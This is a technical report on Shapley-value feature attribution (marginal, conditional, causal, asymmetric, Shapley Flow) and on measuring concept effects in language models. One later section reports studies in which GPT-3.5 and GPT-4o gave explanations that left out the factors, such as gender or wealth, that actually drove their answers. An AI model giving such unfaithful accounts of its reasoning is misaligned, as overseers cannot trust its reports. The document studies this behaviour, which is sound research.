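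Suppose a model predicts how many bicycles a city will rent out on a given day. We start from the average prediction over all days, $f_0$. We then set the features to that day's values one at a time and record how far the expected prediction moves at each step, until it reaches the day's own prediction, $f(x)$. The size of a feature's step depends on which features we set before it, so we average over all orders. If $v(S)$ is the expected prediction once the features in $S$ have their values, the Shapley value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

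$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The steps lead from $f_0$ to $f(x)$ in every order, so the Shapley values always sum to $f(x) - f_0$, a property called efficiency.

### Three ways to fill in the absent features

A model needs a value for every input, so computing $v(S)$ requires a rule for the features outside $S$, written $\bar S$ here. Three rules are common:

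- Marginal: draw them from the whole dataset, whatever the values in $S$, so that $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
- Conditional: draw them from cases that share the values in $S$, so that $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- Causal: set the features in $S$ by intervention and let the others respond, so that $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$.

If we set the season to winter, the marginal rule still fills in July temperatures, while the conditional and causal rules fill in winter ones. If we instead set the temperature to 30 degrees, the conditional rule usually fills in summer as the season. The causal rule doesn't adjust the season, because temperature doesn't affect it.

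The causal rule comes from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020). It doesn't need a complete causal graph. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and says for each group whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. When all features form one group, the causal values equal the marginal ones if the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones if they influence each other.

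Heskes and colleagues also split each step into a direct and an indirect part. In a given order, let $S$ be the features before $i$ and $R$ the features after it. The direct part is

$$E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)],$$

and the indirect part is

$$E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)] - E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)].$$

The direct part is the effect of setting feature $i$ to its value while the later features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the effect of then letting the later features respond to that value. The two parts always add up to the whole step, and any interaction counts as indirect.

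Under the marginal rule, the later features have the same distribution whether or not we set feature $i$, so the two terms of the indirect part cancel. Marginal Shapley values therefore contain only direct effects, for any model and data.

### Season and temperature

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the versions with a chain in which season influences temperature and the model uses only temperature. Let $x_1$ be the season and $x_2$ the temperature, both measured as deviations from their yearly averages, with

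$$f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2, \qquad E[X_2 \mid x_1] = \alpha x_1.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, the prediction for a day with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$ is 6 above average. Given only the season, we would expect a temperature of 2, so the day is warmer than usual for its season.

Under the causal rule, setting the season first moves the expected prediction from 0 to $2 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, and then setting the temperature moves it to 6. If we set the temperature first, the expected prediction moves from 0 to 6, and setting the season adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders attributes 2 to season and 4 to temperature.

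In 2019 Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. They combined this restriction with the conditional rule, but combining it with the causal rule gives the same results for this chain.

| | Season | Temperature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Symmetric conditional | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Symmetric causal | 2 | 4 | 6 |
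| Asymmetric causal | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total effect of each feature | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The conditional and causal rules agree here only because the arrow runs from season to temperature. If the same correlation came from a hidden common cause, setting $x_1$ would leave $x_2$ unchanged, and the causal values would be 0 and 6. The conditional values would still be 2 and 4, because they depend only on the correlation.

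Heskes and colleagues compared the versions of Shapley values on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012, using a model built from decision trees. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values were almost the same for the two days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, and the symmetric causal values attributed them to both season and temperature.

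They consider the marginal explanation counterintuitive, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. They appeal to norm theory from psychology, in which people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They leave it to user studies to test whether practitioners find the causal values more useful.

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares the two kinds of values on a neural network that controls a robot arm to move a lever. The network's inputs include the angles of the arm's joints and the distances from the gripper to the lever. When the arm was pushing the lever, the marginal values gave more credit to the distances, while the causal values gave more to the joint angles. Remman and colleagues find the causal result more sensible because the network's actions control the joints.

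But they had put the joint angles before the distances in the causal order, and causal Shapley values pass credit from effects to their causes. The result follows largely from the order they chose, so it's weak evidence that the network relies on the joint angles. The software also required them to include the lever's target angle, which influences no other feature, somewhere in the order, and to let the joint angles influence the gripper's opening.

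### Leaving out temperature

If we drop temperature from the vocabulary, substituting its equation into the model gives a prediction of $x_1 + 2U$, where $U$ is the part of the temperature that the season doesn't explain. The total effect of the season is still 4. Its Shapley value is also 4, because it is now the only named feature. The other 2 comes from $U$, which is 1 on this day.

Leaving temperature out of the vocabulary raises the season's symmetric causal credit from 2 to 4 and its marginal credit from 0 to 4. Its asymmetric credit stays at 4.

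The symmetric credit changes because it averages two effects of the season. When the season comes first, its step is its total effect, which is 4. When the temperature comes first, the season's step is its controlled direct effect with temperature held fixed, which is 0. A controlled direct effect depends on which mediators are in the vocabulary.

Adding features can make the season's credit arbitrarily small, even though its total effect remains 4. Suppose the model also receives an exact copy of the season and ignores it, and temperature responds to the copy instead of directly to the season. The season then gets 4 if it comes first of the three features and 0 otherwise, so its credit is $4/3$. With a chain of $k$ copies between the season and temperature, its credit is $4/(k+2)$.

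*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) contains a similar chain. The expected output is 0.5 when we set nothing and 1 when we set the cause, the mediator or both. The cause and the mediator each get a causal Shapley value of 0.25, while the total effect of the cause, relative to the average output, is 0.5.

The last row of the table above shows why. The total effects of season and temperature sum to 10, but the prediction is 6 above average. Season accounts for 4 of temperature's 6, so the sum counts that 4 twice. Any method whose credits must sum to 6 must give at least one feature less than its total effect. The argument that total effects don't depend on the choice of mediators therefore doesn't extend to credits that must sum to the prediction's difference from average, even if each step in the calculation lets the other features respond.

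In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) made the same complaint about causal Shapley values, which give a feature less credit merely because the graph includes variables downstream of it.

### When causes always come first

The asymmetric version kept the season's credit at 4, but it has its own weakness, which Heskes and colleagues demonstrate with the XOR function. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coins, and let the model output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Take an input for which the output is 1. The expected output is ½ with neither coin set, ½ with either one set, and 1 with both set. The coin we set second gets the whole ½, so each gets ¼ on average over the two orders.

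Suppose someone adds an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ with zero strength. The data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric version can now use only the order in which $X_1$ comes first. The credits jump from ¼ each to 0 for $X_1$ and ½ for $X_2$. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in simulations with trained neural networks, whereas the symmetric causal values changed smoothly as the arrow's strength approached zero.

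The total effect of $X_1$, averaged over the other coin, is indeed zero, but so is the total effect of $X_2$. The whole ½ comes from the interaction between the coins. Because the credits must add up to ½, the asymmetric version assigns all of it to whichever coin comes later in the graph. An analyst who is unsure whether a weak arrow exists can therefore get very different explanations depending on whether they draw it.

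### Credit on arrows

Shapley Flow avoids this competition for credit by assigning credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. Wang and colleagues compare the input to be explained with a background input. Each arrow carries its source's current value to its target, and when an arrow is "removed", the target keeps using the source's background value.

For the season and temperature chain, let the background be an average day, with both variables at 0. The graph also needs a source for $U$, the weather that the season doesn't explain. The credits are:

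| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season → temperature | 4 |
| Other weather → temperature | 2 |
| Season → prediction | 0 |
| Temperature → prediction | 6 |

A feature's credit is its total effect, the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows, so season gets 4 and temperature gets 6. Credit for one doesn't reduce credit for the other, because their arrows are at different places in the graph.

The credit on the arrows that cross an explanation boundary must sum to 6. The boundary is a cut in the causal graph that determines which part counts as the model being explained. If we draw the cut just before the prediction, it crosses the last two arrows, and season and temperature get their marginal values of 0 and 6. If we draw it just after the sources, the "model" includes how the season influences the temperature. The season then gets 4 and the other weather gets 2, as in the asymmetric version.

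Wang and colleagues require boundary consistency: an arrow crossed by two boundaries must have the same credit under both. Otherwise, describing the inside of a model in more detail could change the credit of variables upstream of it. Boundary consistency and efficiency at every boundary together imply that the credit flowing into a feature equals the credit flowing out. For temperature, the incoming credit is $4 + 2$, which equals the outgoing credit of 6.

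The algorithm follows a path of arrows from a source to the output and credits the resulting change in the output to every arrow on that path. It repeats this for all paths and averages the credits over the possible orders of the paths. Wang and colleagues prove that only these credits satisfy efficiency, boundary consistency and two of Shapley's other conditions.

If we leave out temperature, the season's arrow leads straight to the prediction and its credit is still 4. Leaving out a mediator doesn't change a source's credit in nonlinear models either, as long as the mediator's noise remains a separate source. That credit can still differ from the total effect, because it is an average over the orders in which we change the sources. If the two coins in the XOR example are sources, their credits depend on such an average.

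Wang and colleagues tested the method on linear models, where the correct answers are known. One set of models used random graphs with ten variables, and the other used 18 measurements from 9,932 people in an American health and nutrition survey. The table gives the mean absolute errors. Wang and colleagues use "indirect effect" to mean the change in the output after an intervention on the feature, which this report calls the total effect.

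| | Direct, survey | Direct, random graphs | Total, survey | Total, random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check. The correct answers come from the same causal graph that they gave to Shapley Flow, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when the graph is wrong. They say they built the survey's graph from a limited understanding of the variables, and they warn that it oversimplifies the real relationships.

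They also explained a nonlinear model's survival prediction for one person in the survey. The marginal version gave age a credit of 0.10, and the asymmetric version, which includes age's influence through blood pressure, gave it 0.16. The conditional version gave it $-0.26$, as if greater age protected this person.

This happens because the conditional version also sets features in non-causal orders. This person's magnesium level is more typical of older people, so once we set magnesium, the expected age is higher than the actual age. Setting age to its actual value then lowers the predicted risk, which shifts attribution from age to magnesium.

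### Making edge credits add up

A list of arrows is harder to read than a list of features, and the features' credits no longer sum to the prediction. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to the loss of this property, known as efficiency, in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They also claim that Shapley Flow leaves out influences that begin at an intermediate feature, such as unseasonable warmth. But Wang and colleagues add a noise source to every feature to represent such influences, and the one for unseasonable warmth receives a credit of 2 in the table of arrows.

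Sun and colleagues' DAG-SHAP fixes the values that arrows in the causal graph carry, one arrow at a time. It uses only orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's credit is again the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows, but here the credits of all features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

In our chain, fixing the arrow from season to temperature moves the expected prediction to 4, and fixing the arrow from temperature to the prediction moves it to 6. Like the asymmetric version, DAG-SHAP therefore gives season 4 and temperature 2, which is again less than temperature's total effect.

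Sun and colleagues criticize the asymmetric version because a cause that always comes before its effects gets no credit for acting together with them. DAG-SHAP reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the XOR example with the zero-strength arrow, the three arrows have three permitted orders. The direct arrow from $X_1$ completes the pair in one of them, and the arrow from $X_2$ completes it in the other two. The credits are therefore $1/6$ and $1/3$, compared with $1/4$ each when the zero-strength arrow is absent. This change is smaller than in the asymmetric version.

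Sun and colleagues use an example to show why reporting each feature's separate effect is not enough. A model predicts the risk of a heart attack from body-mass index and sleep. Compared with a baseline person, someone has an index 5 points higher and sleeps 2 hours less. If the average effects are 1 percentage point per index point and 2 per hour of lost sleep, they sum to 9 percentage points, but the model's prediction for this person might be 11 points higher because the two features reinforce each other. An attribution method should divide all 11 points between the features, for example 6.5 to body-mass index and 4.5 to sleep.

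This is a good reason not to add up average effects, but one doesn't have to divide the 11 points between the features. One can run the model with the higher index alone, with less sleep alone and with both, and report all three results for this person. Together they show how much the features reinforce each other, which the numbers 6.5 and 4.5 don't show. With many features, the list of combinations becomes too long, and dividing the points is more practical.

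All these methods depend on the causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the graph from data and uses it to compute each feature's total causal effect on the prediction target. The analyst doesn't have to supply the graph, but errors in the inferred graph carry over to the credits. If the arrow between season and temperature were reversed, the symmetric causal credit of the season would be 0 instead of 2.

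### The model or the data

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used software package, in 2017. They defined its values by the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation that is easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. In response to SHAP, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the conditional definition is wrong and that the marginal rule gives the right Shapley values.

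They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. The season influences the temperature outdoors, but the number in the season column doesn't influence the number in the temperature column. We can overwrite either one and leave the other as it is. For the input columns, therefore,

$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal rule. This is why other authors often call marginal Shapley values "interventional". The equation requires no knowledge of how the true features influence each other.

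On this view, a feature that the algorithm doesn't use should get no credit. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs that always have the same value and a model that outputs the first. If both inputs are 1, the conditional rule gives each a credit of 0.25, although the model doesn't use the second.

We can extend the example to compare all the versions. Suppose $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in the world and the two are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. One model outputs $X_1$, another outputs $X_2$, and a third outputs their average. All three give the same prediction for every case that can occur. For the input $(1, 1)$, the credits of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are:

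| | Outputs $X_1$ | Outputs $X_2$ | Outputs the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Symmetric causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.375 and 0.125 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |

The marginal values identify which column each model reads. The conditional and asymmetric values can't, because they use only inputs that occur in the data, and the models give the same outputs on those inputs. Someone looking for a programming error, or trying to find out what a broken sensor would do to the output, needs the marginal values.

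The marginal values achieve this by running the models on $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, which never occur. The results are meaningful for these simple models, but a trained model may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike any in its training data, such as a January day at 30 degrees. The marginal values then partly describe behaviour that no user will encounter. Wang and colleagues report this as the main objection to marginal values.

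Heskes and colleagues reply that marginal values leave out root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers, which people would normally call causes. They deliberately don't distinguish features in the world from the model's inputs. Wang and colleagues treat the disagreement as a choice of explanation boundary. An explanation that includes the influence of season on temperature is also faithful to a model, but that model is larger and contains part of the world.

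This dispute is about whether "feature" refers to an input column or to the real-world variable it records, rather than about direct versus total effects. Input columns have no arrows between them, so no column affects the prediction through another, and each column's direct and total effects are the same. The marginal values are "only direct" when we read them as statements about the season itself. Janzing and colleagues are right about the columns, but their argument doesn't show that the actual season has no influence on the prediction.

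*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes functional, conditional and causal irrelevance. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the prediction function doesn't depend on it for any input. It is conditionally irrelevant if it tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the other features, and causally irrelevant if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome. $X_1$ is functionally irrelevant for the model that outputs $X_2$, but setting $X_1$ in the world changes the prediction.

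They advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless the methods target the same notion of irrelevance. Marginal values measure direct effects, and they recovered those exactly in the test of Shapley Flow, so by this standard their error of 0.8 doesn't mean that the method failed.

### Intrinsic contributions

The methods so far estimate what happens when a feature takes a certain value. In the paper with the copied variable, Janzing and colleagues instead ask how much a feature contributes beyond what it inherits from other features. In their example, a delay of train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. To measure B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay, we compare with a day on which B adds no delay to what it inherited from A. If we compared with a day on which B arrives on time, we could attribute to B a delay that arose only because it waited for A.

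To compute a variable's intrinsic causal contribution, we substitute the structural equations into each other until the target is a function of only the noise terms, one for each variable. The contribution is how much learning that variable's noise term reduces uncertainty about the target, averaged over all orders in which we could learn the noise terms. We can measure uncertainty by variance or entropy. The result describes variation across many cases, so it doesn't explain the prediction for a single day.

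Suppose in the bicycle example the season has variance 4 and the other weather $U$ has variance 3. The prediction, $x_1 + 2U$, then has variance $4 + 4 \times 3 = 16$. The season contributes 4 of this, and temperature contributes the 12 due to $U$. If we drop the season from the model, its variation becomes part of the noise in temperature, and temperature's contribution rises to 16.

This dependence on ancestors is intentional. Janzing and colleagues compare it to a document that several authors write in turn. Someone who doesn't know about the first author will credit the second with text the first wrote and the second only passed on. The total effect of temperature, by contrast, stays at 2 per unit.

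Dropping an intermediate variable can also change the contributions. For a simple case, let

$$X = N_X, \qquad Y = X \text{ XOR } N_Y, \qquad Z = Y \text{ XOR } N_Z,$$

where the three noise terms are fair coins. We can't predict $Z$ at all until we know all three coins, so the last one we learn removes the whole uncertainty of one bit. Each variable contributes $1/3$ bit. If we leave out $Y$, then $N_Y$ and $N_Z$ merge into a single noise term for $Z$. Now there are only two terms to learn, and the contribution of $X$ rises to $1/2$ bit. Its average total effect on $Z$ is 0 in both models. As with symmetric causal Shapley values, the result changes because the average over orders depends on how many items there are to put in order.

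Intrinsic contributions also require more knowledge than the graph and the data provide. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent fair coins in the data, and the graph includes $X$ as a possible cause of $Y$. Both $Y = X \text{ XOR } N_Y$ and $Y = N_Y$ are then consistent with the graph and the data. The contribution of $X$ to $Y$ is ½ bit under the first equation and 0 under the second.

Janzing and colleagues defend this with the example of an encrypted text. Without the key, the encrypted text looks independent of the original, even though the original contributed to it. Sun and colleagues think the measure shouldn't be used when an analyst has only a graph and data, because it requires structural equations. We know the model's own equation, since we can run the program, but we usually have to rely on assumptions for the equations that link season, temperature and other features in the world.

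## The effect of a concept in a text on a language model's answer

Readers infer concepts such as an applicant's gender or a patient's headache from names, pronouns and phrases spread over several sentences, so researchers can't change a concept by overwriting one value, as they could in a table. To measure how a concept influences a language model, they rewrite the text so that the concept has another value, and compare the model's outputs on the two versions. As when redrawing a face, they must decide what else should change, such as whether a male nurse rewritten as female should still work in the same department.

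### The causal concept effect

In 2019 Goyal, Shalit and Kim defined the causal concept effect, which is the average total effect of a concept on a classifier's output. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use it for texts. Let $f(X)$ be the model's output for a text $X$, a list with one probability for each possible answer. The average effect of changing a concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ is

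$$CaCE(c \to c') = E[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - E[f(X) \mid do(C = c)].$$

For a single text $x$, the individual causal concept effect is

$$ICaCE(x, c \to c') = f(x_{c'}) - f(x),$$

where $x_{c'}$ is the text that would have resulted from $do(C = c')$ with all noise terms unchanged. Suppose a model rates a CV "weak", "qualified" or "outstanding" with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the rewritten CV gets 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The effect on this CV is then $(0.1, 0, -0.1)$.

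The intervention in these formulas sets only the concept $C$, so other concepts that depend on $C$ change with it. But in practice, which other concepts change depends on the person or program that writes the second text. If none of them change, the comparison measures a direct effect, even though the formulas define a total effect.

### Edited reviews and generated texts

For CEBaB, a dataset that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, human editors took short restaurant reviews and changed one aspect, such as the customer's opinion of the service, while leaving the others alone. The resulting change in a model's answer is a direct effect of that aspect. It is also the total effect if the aspects don't influence each other, as CEBaB's simple graph of four concepts roughly implies. But a customer who has waited an hour may also enjoy the food less, and the edited review wouldn't show that.

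Toker and colleagues instead pass each change through a stated causal model before the language model GPT-4o writes the new text. A program computes the concepts in causal order, using one equation and one noise term for each. It also draws a persona (a few facts about the author) and a template for the structure of the text. GPT-4o then writes the text from the concepts, persona and template, with random sampling switched off. For the second text, the program keeps the same noise terms, persona and template, sets one concept to a new value and recomputes the concepts downstream. GPT-4o then writes the text again. The program recorded the noise terms, so nobody has to infer them, as they would for a photograph.

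The result is a total effect. It includes any change in tone or detail that GPT-4o makes when it writes about a woman instead of a man, because the causal model includes GPT-4o as the writer.

There are three datasets, each with at least eight concepts and texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

- Workplace violence: interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence (1,317 pairs of texts)
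- Disease detection: forum posts about symptoms, from which a model predicts the disease (932 pairs)
- CV screening: personal statements, from which a model predicts whether the applicant is weak, qualified or outstanding (998 pairs)

The equations are simplified and partly invented. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for comparing explanation methods, since each method has to recover the effects on the model even if the equations don't describe real nurses. It would matter for measuring how a model treats real applicants, because a total effect depends on how changing one concept changes the others.

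### The same edit under two concept graphs

One of the interviews is with a 43-year-old male nurse who works in psychiatry. A nurse's department depends on gender, race and noise, and its equation adds 0.5 for men. When the program changes this nurse's gender to female, the sum falls by 0.5 and rounds to intensive care instead of psychiatry. The nurse's other concepts stay the same.

In the equation for violence, gender $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the department $D$ is 2 for psychiatry and 1 for intensive care. With this nurse's other values filled in and the noise at its average, the equation reduces to

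$$\text{risk} = 0.5\,(G + D) + 0.5,$$

where 1 stands for verbal and 2 for physical violence. The program rounds the risk to a whole number, but suppose that a model has learned the formula and outputs the risk without rounding.

| Text | Risk | Change | If gender affects department | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in psychiatry (original) | 2.0 | | | |
| Woman in psychiatry | 1.5 | −0.5 | Direct effect of gender | Total effect of gender |
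| Woman in intensive care | 1.0 | −1.0 | Total effect of gender | Effect of changing two concepts |

An editor told to change only the gender would write about a woman in psychiatry. The resulting $-0.5$ is only the direct effect if the causal graph has an arrow from gender to department, and it is also the total effect if there is no such arrow. Neither text shows whether the arrow exists. If gender does affect department, an analyst whose graph leaves department out will count the whole $-1.0$ as a direct effect of gender.

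### How well explanation methods recover the total effect

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts. They gave GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 only instructions.

The methods get two scores. The error distance averages three measures of how far the estimated effect is from the true one, and is 0 for a perfect estimate. Order-faithfulness measures whether a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text. For each possible answer, it compares the difference between the two true effects with the difference between the two estimated effects. The score is the share of answers for which both differences have the same sign, so random signs would score about 0.5. If changing education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.3 and changing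 race raises it by 0.1, estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 pass the test for this answer, although both are far off. Order-faithfulness can therefore compare methods whose estimates are on different scales.

The table gives averages over models and datasets for five of the methods. "Matching" means finding existing texts that have the new value of the concept but otherwise resemble the original, and comparing the model's outputs on them.

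| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, similarity from a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, similarity of predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general similarity of texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same labels, which gives it an advantage on some of the models. It does best when the model being explained is also a DeBERTa (0.16 and 0.88). For GPT-4o, its scores are 0.48 and 0.70.

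The low score for edits by a language model is surprising because such edits had done better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think that CEBaB rewarded language models for editing as people do, changing as little as possible. Such minimal edits leave the mediators unchanged, so they estimate a direct effect, whereas the benchmark's reference is a total effect.

If that were the whole explanation, telling the editor to let the mediators respond should help. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the editor. The prompt that let mediators vary and fixed only confounders scored 0.57 for error distance and 0.54 for order-faithfulness. The prompt that fixed all other concepts scored 0.54 and 0.58, slightly better on both. (The paper calls the first of these the best prompt, but its own figures don't support this.) Letting Gemini change the mediators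 was of little use because it had not seen the equations and had to guess how an applicant's education would change with gender.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also report that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, which they attribute to training against bias. Their sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last column gives the effect on the true label according to the equations. It is empty for symptoms because they don't affect the disease.

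| Concept | DeBERTa-v3 | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (violence) | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Gender (violence) | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Age (violence) | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Race (CV) | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Gender (CV) | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
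| Age (CV) | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| Headache (disease) | 0.398 | 0.530 | 0.426 | 0.364 | 0.369 | |
| General weakness (disease) | 0.415 | 0.376 | 0.512 | 0.332 | 0.215 | |

These numbers are weak evidence for the claim. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model among the five, and in the violence data it is the most sensitive to race. In the same data, Llama-3.1, whose weights are public, is less sensitive than GPT-4o to all three demographic concepts. Both models are also less sensitive than most of the others to headache and weakness, which nobody trains a model to ignore. A simpler explanation is that the other three models were trained on data in which the equations link race, gender and age to the outcome, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o were not.

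Another problem with the CV scores is that the texts don't always convey the intended concept values, and a model can't respond to a concept that is missing from the text. Human annotators could find only 84.7% of the intended values in the CVs they checked, compared with 97.9% in the interviews and 100% in the forum posts.

Even a reliable low score would not show that a model ignores gender. In the CV data, gender affects the true label only through mediators such as education and work experience, and the rewritten CV changes those too. GPT-4o's score of 0.208 measures its response to all of these changes together. An employer who wants to know whether the model treats a man and a woman with the same CV differently needs the direct effect, which these scores don't measure.

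### The concepts that a model cites

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured direct effects to check the explanations language models give for their answers. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man for a job as a nurse in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept ages, skills and character traits the same, the model chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 times, though none of the explanations mentioned gender.

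The method works as follows. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question so that one concept is missing or has another value, while everything else stays the same. The model under study answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the rewritten and the original question, averaged over the rewritten versions. This is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 if they are the same. For the two nurses it is

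$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42.$$

GPT-4o also reads the explanations and records how often they present the concept as a reason. They never presented gender as one. The faithfulness of a model's explanations is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between this frequency and the concept's effect on the answer. Since a question may contain only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues pooled information across questions with a statistical model.

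They applied the method to 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain, and all three models are now old, so the individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations cited what the men were doing. But changing what they were doing had an effect of only 0.03, while changing their wealth had an effect of 0.64, and no explanation mentioned wealth. When the question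 left out wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that mentioning social status triggered a safety measure that the explanations left out.

Matton and colleagues use direct effects because they expect an explanation to name the concepts that influenced the answer directly, not those that influenced it only through other concepts. That seems right for this purpose, because the text is already written when the model reads the question, and the candidate's gender can no longer change her age or her skills. An explanation that cited gender because women in the population have different work experience would describe the population, not how the model read this question.

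Their direct effect also depends less on the list of concepts than the direct effects in earlier sections do. The rewriting holds everything else in the question fixed, whether or not GPT-4o listed it, so adding a concept to the list doesn't change the effect of another. The result can still depend on how GPT-4o divides the text, such as whether it lists a patient's blood pressure and pulse as two concepts or combines them as "vital signs".

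The division matters when two concepts are each enough to produce the answer, as in the OR example of the first section. If a patient's history and a test result both point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. In that case both effects are close to 0, and an explanation that cites both concepts looks unfaithful even though the model may use both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail for correlated concepts, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

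### Arithmetic problems with the same answer

Two studies estimated both total and direct effects and drew conclusions from the difference between them. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) used word problems, such as one about a man who has 12 trees and plants 13 more. In its causal graph, the numbers in a problem can affect the model's answer through the correct result, as they should, or directly, for instance because the model has often seen a certain number in training.

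For the total effect, they keep the wording and draw new numbers, letting the correct result change with them. For the direct effect, they draw only numbers that give the same correct result, such as 10 and 15 in place of 12 and 13. Among other things, they measure how often the model's answer changes. By this measure, a good model should have a total effect near 1, since new numbers usually change the correct answer, and a direct effect of 0.

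The gap between the total and direct effects is not an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, because they are effects of different changes. If changing 12 and 13 to 40 and 7 gives the total effect, the matching indirect effect would need a problem with the numbers 12 and 13 and the correct result 47, which doesn't exist. The gap is still a useful test, because a large one means that the answer changes with the correct result. A model that ignores the numbers has both effects at 0, and a model that gives an unrelated answer to every new pair of numbers has both close to 1, so neither shows a gap. A large gap doesn't mean that the answer is right, since a model whose answers were always one too high would have the same gap as a perfect one.

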